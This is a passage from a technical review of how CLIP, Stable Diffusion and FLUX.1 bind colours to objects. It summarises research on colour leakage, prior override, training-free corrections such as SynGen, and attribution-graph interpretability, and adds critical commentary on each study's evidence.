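where red′ and apple′ are second vectors for the same words and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Now swapping the colours changes the total, since red′ ⊙ apple′ + blue′ ⊙ cup′ generally differs from blue′ ⊙ apple′ + red′ ⊙ cup′. One vector can therefore hold the pairings in a small scene, which refutes the general form of Kang and colleagues' claim. Whether ordinary photos and captions could teach an encoder to do this is another matter.

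### How much binding fits in one vector

With more objects, there is more to store. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define a measure of how much a model keeps. They list every possible object, such as a red square or a blue circle, and let O record which of them are in a scene. If Z is the model's representation of the scene, its binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

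Here H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are present before we look at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a red apple and a blue cup or a blue apple and a red cup, so H(O) is one bit. With the summed vector from the toy example as Z, H(O | Z) is still one bit, while a vector that separates the two scenes reduces it to zero.

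Knowing that a scene contains something red already gives a little information about its objects, so Huang and colleagues also report what remains after subtracting information about features alone.

The experiments tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and produce a vector, called a spatial token, for each one. A separate summary token represents the whole image, and CLIP uses one like it to compare an image with a caption. The main experiment used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without captions, on images of 18 coloured shapes. Each image had 39.9 bits of binding information to recover.

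| Tokens | Probe | Binding information | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary | Deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Spatial | Attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The probes recovered almost all the binding information from the spatial tokens, but less than half of it from the summary token. These figures are lower bounds, since a better probe might recover more. The linear probe recovered almost nothing beyond features. The quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of entries, recovered nearly as much as the deep network, which fits with Uselis and colleagues' finding that products carry the pairing. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear probes did far better on CLIP, but mostly with two objects in a scene. With more objects, their accuracy on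 images fell from about 90% to about 60%.

Huang and colleagues also tested CLIP, using its summary token together with the average of its spatial tokens. On scenes with seven colours and seven shapes, these contained 48% of the binding information beyond features, or 56% in a version that takes larger images. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, had 42% in the same test, so CLIP's captions can't be the whole explanation. Compressing a crowded image into one or two vectors is probably enough to lose much of the pairing between colours and shapes. A probe shows only that the information is present, and a model may still fail to use it.

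### Matching words to parts of the image

If the spatial tokens keep the pairings, comparing words with patches makes more sense than comparing a whole caption with a whole image. Kang and colleagues computed the similarity of every word to every patch and trained a small network to score the grid of similarities. This raised accuracy on their rendered shapes from 20% to 40%, where chance is 25%. On a two-choice test of objects in natural colours, accuracy rose from 63% to 96%.

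*ABE-CLIP*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), does something similar without any training. A grammar parser first picks out the pairs in the caption, such as "red" with "cube" and "yellow" with "cylinder". The method then adjusts the vector for each object word:

cube′ = cube + b⁺ − b⁻

To get b⁺, it takes words similar to "cube", measures how adding "red" changes each one's vector, and averages the changes. It gets b⁻ the same way from "yellow", the colour of the other object. Finally, it compares each word with the five patches that match it best, averages the results over the caption, and combines that average with CLIP's usual score.

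The gains depend heavily on the model underneath. FG-CLIP is a variant of CLIP whose training also matched phrases to regions of the image. These are the accuracies on three two-choice tests, where chance is 50%:

| Test | CLIP | CLIP with ABE | FG-CLIP | FG-CLIP with ABE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped attributes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 61.9% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 84.5% |
| Swapped attributes, SugarCrepe | 64.9% | 64.9% | 71.0% | 82.0% |
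| Swapped colours in COCO captions | 63.2% | 66.3% | 72.3% | 85.5% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary CLIP gains so little because its patches don't match individual words well. When they mapped which patches matched the word "strawberry", CLIP's map missed the strawberry, while FG-CLIP's picked out some of the right patches. A larger version of CLIP gained even less. The scores may be slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose the balance between the old and new scores by trying different values on the test sets.

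Object-centric variants of CLIP change the architecture instead. OC-CLIP, which Zhang and colleagues describe, adds a module that matches objects in the image to objects in the caption, much like the object slots that Greff and colleagues discuss. It needs a parser to turn the caption into a graph of objects and their attributes, and a parsing error leads to a wrong match. ABE-CLIP also depends on a parser. In both methods, the parser determines which colour belongs to which noun, rather than CLIP's text encoder.

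## Stable Diffusion and colours that spread between objects

CLIP matches a caption to an image using a single vector for the caption, but Stable Diffusion's text encoder passes on a separate vector for every token in the prompt, padded to 77 positions. The vectors for "blue" and "cup" could therefore still encode that the two words belong together. Researchers have studied how this pairing then fails, mostly in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 and other generators from 2022 and 2023. The error rates they report are for these older models, and newer ones make far fewer colour errors on short prompts.

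### How a region of the image gets its colour

The image draws on the token vectors through cross-attention, which Feng and colleagues write as

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The result is then

O = MV

Q contains a query vector for each region of the unfinished image. K and V contain a key vector and a value vector for each token, both computed from the token's text vector, and d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. Multiplying a region's query by a token's key gives a score. The softmax turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and O contains the resulting weighted average of the value vectors for each region. A token's attention map shows its weight at each region of the image.

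This example uses invented numbers. It has only two regions and ignores every word except "red", "apple", "blue" and "cup". The scores are the inputs to the softmax, already divided by √d.

| Region (invented numbers) | red | apple | blue | cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, scores | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple, weights | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cup, scores | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cup, weights | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
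| Cup when "red" also covers it, scores | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cup when "red" also covers it, weights | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Suppose each value vector has two entries, an amount of red and an amount of blue. The vector for "red" is (1, 0), the vector for "blue" is (0, 1), and the vectors for the two nouns are (0, 0). Normally the cup's region receives 0.03 of red and 0.25 of blue. If the attention map for "red" also covers the cup, the region receives 0.21 of both colours, and the cup may come out purple or with red patches.

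The same thing can happen when the attention maps are correct. Say the text encoder has mixed some of "red" into "cup", so that the value for "cup" is (0.3, 0). With the normal weights, the cup's region receives 0.03 + 0.68 × 0.3 = 0.24 of red and 0.25 of blue. The two faults produce almost the same cup, so we can't tell from the picture which one occurred.

### Contaminated words and overlapping maps

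Feng and colleagues proposed both faults as causes of misbinding. CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so each token's vector can include information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In "a red apple and a blue cup", the vector for "cup" can pick up "red", but the vector for "apple" can't pick up "blue".

To demonstrate this, they encoded two prompts, "a red apple" and "a green bag and a red apple". They generated an image from the short prompt, then replaced its token vectors with the vectors for the same words from the long prompt and generated again from the same noise. The second image was made without the vectors for "a green bag", but its apple had a large patch of solid green. Encoding the long prompt had mixed information about "green" into the vectors for "a red apple".

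In their example of overlapping maps, which has a bear and a bird, the map for "bird" covered the bird but also covered the bear's mouth in all five layers they examined, and the bear came out with something like a beak.

Each of these is a single case, chosen as an illustration. There is broader evidence for contaminated words from Hu and colleagues, who ran their cat-and-dog test on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The cat's sunglasses appeared in 69.6% of the images made from the vector for "dog" alone. They also tried the end tokens, the padding after the last word, which can draw on the entire prompt. These alone produced sunglasses in 75.0% of images, so cleaning up the words would still leave a route for the wrong attribute. (Oddly, the full prompt produced sunglasses in only 22.6%, although it asked for them.)

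The text encoder's left-to-right processing may also affect which objects appear at all. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) attributes both lost information and a bias towards the first-mentioned object to this processing. Adjusting the text vectors, without retraining, improved the paper's measure of balance between the objects by 125%.

Reading direction can't be the whole explanation, because leakage also occurs with an encoder that doesn't read from left to right. DeepFloyd IF, another generator from this period, uses the text encoder T5, in which every token can draw on all the others. In *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024) had people check for leakage on two-colour prompts. They found it 73.0% of the time for DeepFloyd IF and 64.9% for Stable Diffusion. The two generators differ in many other ways,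 and an encoder that mixes words in both directions could also contaminate those words.

Feng and colleagues argue that inaccurate attention maps contribute little to colour leakage. In one of their images, the word "yellow" described a kitchen, and its attention map slightly covered the black and white floor tiles, but the tiles had no yellow in them. This is weak evidence, because a slight overlap should have only a slight effect. Later corrections are a better test of which fault matters more, because some change only the text vectors and others change only the attention.

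### Pictures from inside the text encoder

A text encoder processes the prompt in a series of layers, and the image generator normally receives only the last layer's output. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) examined the earlier layers by generating images from them. They took the token vectors after a given layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation step, and passed the result to the image generator. Without the normalisation, the images were meaningless.

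They did this for every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd IF, with four seeds per prompt. People and GPT-4V, a vision–language model, then answered questions about each image, such as whether a given object appeared in the right colour.

Among prompts whose final image was correct, simpler prompts produced correct images at earlier layers. In DeepFloyd IF, single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16, single coloured objects between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. Images from early layers often had the right colours and objects in the wrong combinations, and Toker and colleagues describe these layers as a "bag of concepts". For one prompt about a raccoon and a rocket, blue and pink both appeared early, but the rocket turned blue only at the last layer.

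The encoders also differed in which object they produced first. In captions with two nouns, Stable Diffusion's encoder tended to produce the first-mentioned noun at an earlier layer, whatever its grammatical role. T5 tended to start with the noun that the other depended on grammatically, even if it came second in the caption. The Stable Diffusion result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that CLIP favours the first-mentioned object.

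On simple prompts, about 80% of the failed images had a correct counterpart at an earlier layer. In some of these cases, the encoder probably represented the prompt correctly and then lost that information in later layers. If the generator draws a green car from layer 16 but not from layer 24, the later layers have changed something that affects the image.

But the figure covers prompts for one coloured object or for a relation such as a cat in a box. A prompt for one coloured object has no second colour to swap, so we can't learn much from these failures about binding between objects. The share with an earlier success was lower for prompts with two coloured objects.

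Trying several layers also inflates the figure. If three of the earlier layers each had an independent 40% chance of giving a correct image, at least one would do so 78% of the time, even if the encoder never lost anything. Every image also depends on the generator, so an error in the final image could still arise in cross-attention.

For two coloured objects, Toker and colleagues looked more closely at prompts that failed at least 75% of the time, and distinguished two patterns:

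- At least one object never appeared in its requested colour at any earlier layer. This accounted for 70% of cases in Stable Diffusion and 40% in DeepFloyd IF. With "a black bird and a green bear", for example, the bear was black throughout, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase.
- Each object appeared in its colour at some layer, but the final image didn't combine them. With "a green cat and a blue rocket", the green cat and the blue rocket both turned up separately.

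The second pattern is more likely to be a true binding failure. It made up a minority of Stable Diffusion's errors, so many of the errors may come from prior override or from an inability to draw the object in the requested colour.

The encoder's later layers usually establish the pairing, since correct pairs of coloured objects rarely appear before layer 20, but they sometimes spoil an image that was already correct. Because most images need those layers, stopping the encoder early wouldn't be a general remedy.

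### Corrections during generation

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers proposed many ways to correct these errors during image generation, without retraining the generator. Most use a grammar parser to pair each colour with its noun, then enforce those pairs in the text vectors, the attention maps or both.

**Structured guidance.** Feng and colleagues changed the text vectors. They encode each noun phrase separately, so that "a blue cup" yields a vector for "cup" that has never been near "red". They insert the phrase's vectors into a copy of the full prompt's vectors, at the matching positions, and average the results:

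O = (MV₀ + MV₁ + … + MVₖ) / (k + 1)

Here V₀ comes from the full prompt and V₁ to Vₖ come from the k copies. The attention map M is the same in every term, so the layout hardly changes.

The formula may explain why the effect is small. The apple-and-cup prompt gives three terms, and only the one for "a blue cup" contains a clean version of "cup", while the other two still use the contaminated one. In the invented example, the red in "cup" would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. Many of the images looked so much like Stable Diffusion's that Feng and colleagues removed the most similar 20% of pairs before asking people to compare them. On natural captions, people preferred the new image 42% of the time and the old one 36% of the time. Better colours were the reason for only 14% of the wins, and fewer missing objects for 31%.

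**Attend-and-Excite.** Chefer and colleagues left the text vectors alone and changed the unfinished image. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which we can write as z. If A_s is the attention map for the object word s, their loss is

L = max_s (1 − max A_s)

The inner maximum finds the region where the word has the most weight, and the outer one picks the word whose best region is weakest. If no region pays much attention to "cup", L is large. The method then adjusts the latent to reduce the loss:

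z′ = z − α∇L

where α sets the size of the adjustment. It does this in the first 25 of 50 steps, and repeats the adjustment at a few of them until every object word reaches a minimum weight, which rises from 0.05 to 0.8. Chefer and colleagues blur the maps first, because otherwise a single strong patch could satisfy the loss without a whole object.

This loss has no term for colours. Chefer and colleagues still expected it to help with them, because the vector for "cup" already contains information from "blue" in the prompt, so drawing the cup should also bring in its colour. But the mixing that adds blue to this vector is the same mixing that contaminates words, so it may add some red too.

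**SynGen.** Rassin and colleagues also adjust the latent, but their loss uses the grammar. They rescale each word's attention map so that it adds up to 1 over the whole image, and measure the distance between two maps A and B as

dist(A, B) = ½ Σ A log(A/B) + ½ Σ B log(B/A)

where the sums run over the regions of the image. The distance is zero if the maps are identical. The loss has two parts, L = L_pos + L_neg. For the apple and the cup,

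L_pos = dist(red, apple) + dist(blue, cup)

This pulls each colour towards its own object. In general, the other part is

L_neg = −Σᵢ (1/|Uᵢ|) Σ₍ₘ,ₙ₎ Σᵤ ½ [dist(m, u) + dist(u, n)]

For each noun phrase i, each pair (m, n) is a modifier m and its noun n, and u runs over Uᵢ, the words outside the phrase. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the maps for "red" and "apple" become more different from those for "blue" and "cup".

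In the invented example, dist(red, apple) is 0.04 when "red" stays on the apple and 0.62 when it also covers the cup, so L_pos strongly pushes the latent toward keeping "red" on the apple.

Rassin and colleagues tested this on the same prompts as plain Stable Diffusion, which had put 59% of properties on the right entity and 69% somewhere they didn't belong. The figures were 95% and 24% for SynGen, and 82% and 64% for Attend-and-Excite. On a harder set, with up to three modifiers per noun, SynGen put 75% of properties on the right entity, up from 48%.

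Both parts of the loss are necessary. When people chose the best of four versions of an image, a majority picked the full loss in 27% of cases, plain Stable Diffusion in 4%, L_neg alone in 3% and L_pos alone in none. The other 66% had no majority winner.

SynGen doesn't alter the text vectors, so its success shows that an image can be correct even when the word vectors are contaminated. This is evidence against Feng and colleagues' view that attention matters little. It doesn't prove that overlapping attention maps were the original cause, since strengthening "blue" on the cup could also suppress some red carried by the vector for "cup". SynGen takes about 9.8 seconds per image, compared with 4 for Stable Diffusion, and it doesn't help with pairs that the parser misses.

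Trusca and colleagues address both faults with focused cross-attention and DisCLIP. Focused cross-attention runs the generator once to find where each object's attention lies, then again from the same noise. In the second run, it sets a colour's score to minus infinity before the softmax wherever the colour's own object had little attention, so the colour has no weight there. In the leaking cup from the invented example, "red" drops from 0.21 to 0 and "blue" rises to 0.26. The first run can stop after 10% of the steps with almost no loss of accuracy.

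The restriction can't remove red that is already in the vector for "cup". DisCLIP is meant to address this by encoding the phrases separately, as structured guidance does, but appending the new vectors to the prompt's instead of averaging them. It also shortens the higher-level phrases to their main nouns, so that the encoder processes "apple" and "cup" together without any colours to mix up.

**Token merging.** Hu and colleagues add up the vectors for an object and its attributes, and give the generator the sum in their place:

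cup* = blue + cup

Since "blue" no longer has its own attention map, it can't cover a different region from "cup". Adding vectors causes the superposition problem, but here each object has its own sum, much like an object slot. Hu and colleagues also replace the end tokens with those from a prompt that names only the objects, such as "an apple and a cup". They then adjust the merged vectors with two losses during the first 20% of steps. One concentrates each attention map on a smaller area, and the other makes the merged vector act on the image like the phrase it replaces.

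On the colour prompts of T2I-CompBench, where a vision-language model scores the images from 0 to 1, merging and new end tokens raised SDXL's score from 0.64 to 0.66. Adding the loss that concentrates attention raised it to 0.75, and the full method reached 0.77. The concentration loss without merging scored 0.60, below unmodified SDXL. Neither cleaner vectors nor more concentrated attention maps improved the score much on their own, as we would expect if both faults were at work.

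### Results on two-colour prompts

Structured guidance raised the share of fully correct images from 19.2% to 22.7% on CC-500, Feng and colleagues' set of two-colour prompts. Trusca and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own raters and found almost no difference. They also measured how often an object was at least partly in the other object's colour, which they call leakage.

| Method | Both objects right | At least one right | Leakage |
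|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 20.7% | 76.9% | 64.9% |
| Structured guidance | 21.2% | 77.2% | 63.9% |
| Stable Diffusion with focused attention and DisCLIP | 22.2% | 80.8% | 56.8% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 46.8% | 88.4% | 65.4% |
| Attend-and-Excite with focused attention and DisCLIP | 60.2% | 94.3% | 64.5% |
| SynGen | 45.3% | 90.3% | 32.1% |
| SynGen with focused attention and DisCLIP | 47.2% | 91.2% | 27.4% |
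| DeepFloyd IF | 35.6% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepFloyd IF with focused attention | 43.1% | 82.6% | 60.6% |

Attend-and-Excite more than doubled the share of fully correct images without reducing leakage. Most of its gain must come from drawing objects that Stable Diffusion would have left out. SynGen did about as well on correct images but halved the leakage, as we would expect from a loss that pushes colours away from the wrong objects.

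The method with the most correct images, at 60.2%, also leaked 64.5% of the time. If both figures are shares of images, at least 24.7% of the images counted as both correct and leaking. The raters must then have accepted a blue cup with some red on it as blue, so a stricter standard would lower the scores of every method that leaks a lot.

Even the best result here left two images in five wrong, on prompts with just two objects and two colours.

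### Similar and distant colours

Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Color Bind*, objected that such methods had relied on coarse automatic scores or small human studies, and measured the colours directly instead. They prompted for two objects in named web colours, such as sky blue and hot pink, chosen from 35 that Stable Diffusion could draw fairly reliably on single objects. They left out objects with a strong usual colour, such as bananas, which largely removed prior override.

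To score an image, a segmentation model first cuts out each object. The object's pixels are then grouped into five main colours, and any colour covering less than 20% of the object is ignored. The object counts as correct if the closest remaining colour differs from the requested one by less than 10 on a scale designed to match human perception.

The table gives the share of correct objects. The first four rows use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the last three use version 1.5. Rich Text applies a loss for the exact colour inside each object's outline, and Bounded Attention requires a box for each object. In the last column, an object also counts as correct if it has the other object's colour.

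| Method | One object | Two similar colours | Two distant colours | Distant, either colour accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51% | 38% | 28% | 45% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 55% | 46% | 38% | 46% |
| Structured guidance | 58% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| SynGen | 45% | 49% | 56% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 53% | 36% | 30% | 48% |
| Rich Text | 29% | 35% | 30% | 32% |
| Bounded Attention | 43% | 55% | 29% | 48% |

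Shomer Chai and colleagues conclude that, apart from SynGen, these methods perform about as well as the models they build on and still struggle with distant colours. Their results support this for Rich Text and Bounded Attention. But Attend-and-Excite and structured guidance both score about 10 points above Stable Diffusion 1.4 on distant colours, so the conclusion is too strong. The gains are modest, though, and every method except SynGen still gets more than 60% of the objects wrong.

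SynGen doubled the accuracy on distant colours. Its accuracy was lower on similar colours, which are easier for most of the other methods. Shomer Chai and colleagues blame the part of the loss that pushes unrelated words apart, which may exaggerate the difference between two colours that should look alike. SynGen was still 11 points better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on similar colours, but it was 6 points worse on single objects, so the extra loss does some harm when there is nothing to separate.

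The absolute scores are low partly because the test is strict about shades. Plain Stable Diffusion got even single objects right only about half the time. Shomer Chai and colleagues checked the test's threshold of 10 by asking people whether colours were close enough. The threshold accepted only 64% of the colours that people accepted and rejected 69% of those that people rejected. Other thresholds matched people's judgements less well.

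The last column is more useful for studying binding, because it separates wrong shades from colours that belong to the other object. On distant colours, accepting either colour raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score by 17 points and version 2.1's by 24 points, from 26% to 50%. SynGen's score rose by only 1 point, because swaps and strong leakage had almost disappeared. Nearly all of its remaining errors were colours that the prompt hadn't requested for either object.

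Shomer Chai and colleagues correct colours by editing the finished image. Their method aligns the attention maps for each object and its colour with the object's map from a prompt without colours. It also pushes each object towards an exact colour value, which the user has to supply. Applied to SynGen's images, the method raised accuracy on distant colours by 17 percentage points, to 73%. Those images had few swapped colours left to correct, so most of the gain probably came from more accurate shades.

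## FLUX.1 and the tracing of a wrong colour to its source

FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, makes far fewer colour errors on short prompts than Stable Diffusion. It differs from Stable Diffusion in its text encoder, network layout and form of attention.

FLUX.1 takes its vectors for individual words from T5, which DeepFloyd IF also used, instead of from CLIP. CLIP still supplies one summary vector for the whole prompt, which rescales signals throughout the network. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a similar design, takes word vectors from both encoders, according to *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025).

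FLUX.1 is a stack of 57 blocks, each combining attention with a small network (an MLP) that processes each position separately. The first 19 blocks process text and image positions in separate streams with their own weights, while the last 38 use the same weights for both.

The two streams exchange information through joint attention. In the notation of *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025), this is

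A = softmax([Qₜ ⊕ Qᵢ][Kₜ ⊕ Kᵢ]ᵀ / √d) [Vₜ ⊕ Vᵢ]

where t stands for text, i stands for image, and ⊕ joins the two sets of positions into one list. Unlike in cross-attention, every position has a query, a key and a value. Whatever the token "cup" picks up from the half-formed image can therefore pass to other parts of it, which gives a wrong colour more routes to an object.

T5 may do some of the grouping before image generation starts. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators to draw two objects in a given arrangement, and all of them learned the task almost perfectly. When the words were encoded as random vectors, the generator used one part of its attention to read the spatial relation and another to read each object's attributes. When T5 encoded them, the generator read the relation and the attributes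 from a single text token.

### Breaking the network into readable features

Mazur and colleagues developed DifFRACT, published in June 2026, to trace what each part of FLUX.1 contributes to the next. They mainly used FLUX.1 schnell, the fast version that takes four steps. The method works as follows:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** An MLP turns one list of 3,072 numbers into another, and the individual numbers have no clear meaning. Mazur and colleagues trained a substitute, called a transcoder, to predict the MLP's output using 49,152 features, of which at most about 1% are active at a typical position. Many of these are readable. One is active on red regions of any object, for example, and another on the words "teddy bear". They trained 32 transcoders, one per stream for each of the first 16 blocks.
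2. **Freeze the rest.** For one prompt at one step, they record the attention weights and hold them fixed, along with the factors that rescale each vector. They also add back whatever the transcoders got wrong, so the output stays the same. With all this fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier signals.
3. **Compute the contributions.** They pick a target, such as the feature for blue at a position on the cup. An earlier feature contributes its activation z multiplied by a weight w, which measures how strongly its output affects the target through the frozen network. The target's total input is

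   h = constant + Σ z w + contributions from the transcoders' errors and from the original inputs

4. **Work backwards.** They repeat the calculation for the strongest contributors, up to 1,000 times, and then drop the weak ones. The result is a graph of typically about 300 nodes, which takes around 40 minutes to compute.
5. **Test the graph.** They multiply a feature's activation by a number α while the model generates an image, and look at the final picture. Setting α to 0 would switch the feature off, and a negative α reverses its effect.

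### How early the prompt matters

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four steps and added up the sizes of all the contributions in each graph. They repeated this on FLUX.1 dev, a slower version that takes 50 steps, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table shows the share that came from the text stream.

| Noise level | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
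|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (first step) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 75% | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 50% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 25% (last step of schnell) | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The high share at the start is unsurprising, because the image is still pure noise and the model has little else to use. The steep fall matters more for binding, because if FLUX.1 has started to draw a red cup after the first step or two, the word "blue" has little influence left to correct it. The model must therefore largely settle early which object gets which colour.

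An intervention by Mazur and colleagues supports this. On 12 prompts with a cat, they reversed the text features for "cat" using α = −30. The cat disappeared from 72.2% of the images when they did this in the first two steps, but from none of 36 images when they did it in the last two. On one prompt for a watercolour, they could likewise remove the style only in the early steps.

These tests changed an object and a style, but the evidence on colour is less direct. In an early block of FLUX.1 schnell, features for red and white regions are most active in the first two steps, while features for edges and lines peak in the last two. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) found that colour occupies three dimensions of the compressed image in FLUX.1 dev, and used them to predict the final colours from an unfinished image. By step 10 of 50, their error for the average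 colour of a single-object image was 13 on a perceptual scale, close to the 10 that remained at the end. The error for individual pixels was 31 at that point and fell to 14 by step 30.

To study binding, we need to know where each colour goes. The average colour reveals little about this, because a red apple with a blue cup has roughly the same average as a blue apple with a red cup. Noise accounts for some of the error in individual pixels, so the model may have assigned the colours before this method could detect the assignment.

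### Red features behind a blue cup

FLUX.1's text stream seems to keep phrases together. For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for the image feature "red" included text features for "left". When Mazur and colleagues swapped the two objects, the graph included features for "right" instead. They then amplified the "right" features and reversed the "left" features on 16 prompts with five seeds each, and the red object moved to the right half in 85% of the images. The opposite change should have no effect, because the red object was already on the left, and the composition stayed the same in 97.5% of the images.

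The grouping isn't perfect. For "a red apple and a blue cup", they traced a feature active on blue regions. Its main sources were features for blue, as expected, but a few text features for red also contributed, 10 to 100 times more weakly. If these red features make colours leak, amplifying them should turn the cup red. With α = 100, the cup turned red on three of five seeds. On the other two, the red features weren't among the sources, and the background turned red while the cup stayed blue.

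A larger test gave a weaker result. Across 16 prompts with a red and a blue object, again with five seeds each, the blue object turned red in 25% of images at α = 30 and in 20% at α = 100. The surroundings turned red more often, in 62.5% of images at α = 30 and 65% at α = 100. These figures come from one annotator. Labels from a vision–language model for the same α = 100 images gave 32.5% for the blue object and 55% for the surroundings.

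Mazur and colleagues conclude that the causal direction is clear and that the cause of leakage can be localised to specific features. I would be more cautious about using this result to explain ordinary errors. The experiment shows that red from the prompt can reach the cup if it is strong enough, but the intervention itself caused the leakage. Multiplying almost any feature for red by 100 might turn something red, and the experiment included no comparison with red features from outside the graph. It would be more convincing to collect images in which the cup came out red without intervention, switch these features off, and see whether the cup turned blue.

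### Why the stop sign stays red

The experiments on prior override are stronger because they start from errors that FLUX.1 makes on its own. Mazur and colleagues used prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, all of which tended to come out red. For the stop sign, text features for red things, active on the words "stop sign", pushed the image feature for red up, while text features for white pushed it down. With invented contributions of +6 and −4, for example, the total would be +2 and the sign would still come out red.

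Reversing the image feature for red fixed only a minority of the images. Also reversing three text features associated with red objects, picked from the graph, gave the requested colour on 26 to 30 of the 30 seeds for each prompt.

To test whether any four features would have worked as well as those four, Mazur and colleagues kept the image feature for red and chose the other three in different ways. They used eight prompts with 30 seeds each and α = −80. "Co-activated" features are those that tended to be active alongside the image feature across 48 other prompts.

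| Features reversed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Image feature for red only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With three co-activated features | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

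The difference between 82.1% and 76.7% isn't statistically significant, so the graph was no better than co-activation at producing the requested colour, but it destroyed fewer objects. Nearly all the objects it destroyed came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, which failed on all 30 seeds. It destroyed only about three objects in the other 210 images. Red may be so central to how FLUX.1 represents a strawberry that the strawberry is lost when the red is removed.

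The graph had a clearer advantage in FLUX.1 dev. Among the images that had been red at baseline, a vision–language model found the requested colour in 81.9% with the graph's features and 62.7% with co-activated features. The share of objects destroyed was 7.2% with the graph's features and 31.3% with co-activated features.

The pomegranate's blue probably came from the prompt, once the competing red was gone. An α of −80 does much more than switch a feature off, so the intervention might have forced the object to be any colour but red, but that would not easily explain why the pomegranate turned blue in particular. When Mazur and colleagues reversed the red features at a lower strength on a prompt for a red apple, the apple mostly turned green, another common colour for apples.

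Leakage and prior override can therefore produce the same picture for different reasons. Suppose the prompt "a red car and a white stop sign" produces a red sign. If the red comes from features active on the word "red", the colour has leaked from the car. If it comes from features active on "stop sign", the sign has reverted to its usual colour. A correction like SynGen, which separates the attention maps of "red" and "sign", might fix the first error but would not remove the source of the second.

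In another kind of failure, the text stream seems to represent an unusual request correctly, but the image stream doesn't follow it. When the prompt was "a bicycle with square wheels", the text feature for roundness became much weaker, as it should, but the wheels stayed round. Reversing that feature had no effect, and amplifying image features for angular shapes only added square outlines around the round wheels.

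A graph explains one feature at one position and one step, so it can't account for a whole image. For image features, readable sources make up only 46% of the input to be explained in the final graph, and error terms make up 30%. The last three blocks with separate streams and the 38 shared blocks aren't modelled, although the interventions pass through them on the way to the final picture. For leakage, the most serious limit is that attention is frozen, so a graph can show that red reached the cup through attention but not why the cup's region attended to "red".

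### Where the prompt's meaning goes

By the last block with separate streams, most of the text features that Mazur and colleagues examined were no longer tied to words. Many were active only on the token that marks the end of the text. Newer generators, whose encoders are chat models, have more such tokens because they wrap the prompt in a chat template, with markers that close the user's message and open the assistant's reply.

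*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five template tokens in Qwen Image. On short prompts, these tokens received 76% of the attention from the image to the text, yet they carried almost no information about the prompt when they left the encoder. Replacing them with an average from 100 other prompts usually left the image nearly unchanged.

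Inside the generator, they become more important. Li and colleagues ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" side by side and copied attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, from the second run into the first. Copying the heads that attended most to the prompt's words did not produce a banana. When they started with the heads that attended least to those words, copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to produce one.

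Li and colleagues then blocked particular connections. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the prompt, the apple remained intact, but when they stopped those tokens from attending to the image in the first two blocks, the apple disappeared. They conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image in the first block, passes from the image to the template tokens in the second, and returns to the image in later blocks.

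However, copying only the template tokens' signals from the banana run disrupted the apple without ever producing a banana, so some of the object's identity must be in the image and the prompt's own tokens. Heavy attention to a token is also poor evidence that the token matters. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that suppressing the most-attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3, nearly all of them text tokens, had no detectable effect on how well images matched their prompts, including a small set of prompts on colour binding, position and counting. Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, so its heavily attended tokens may have a different role from those in FLUX.1.

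Li and colleagues' swaps involved one object at a time. If a prompt describes an apple and a cup, the same few template tokens might have to hold two objects and two colours. This could cause the kind of interference that affects CLIP's summary vector, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Taking a colour from a reference image

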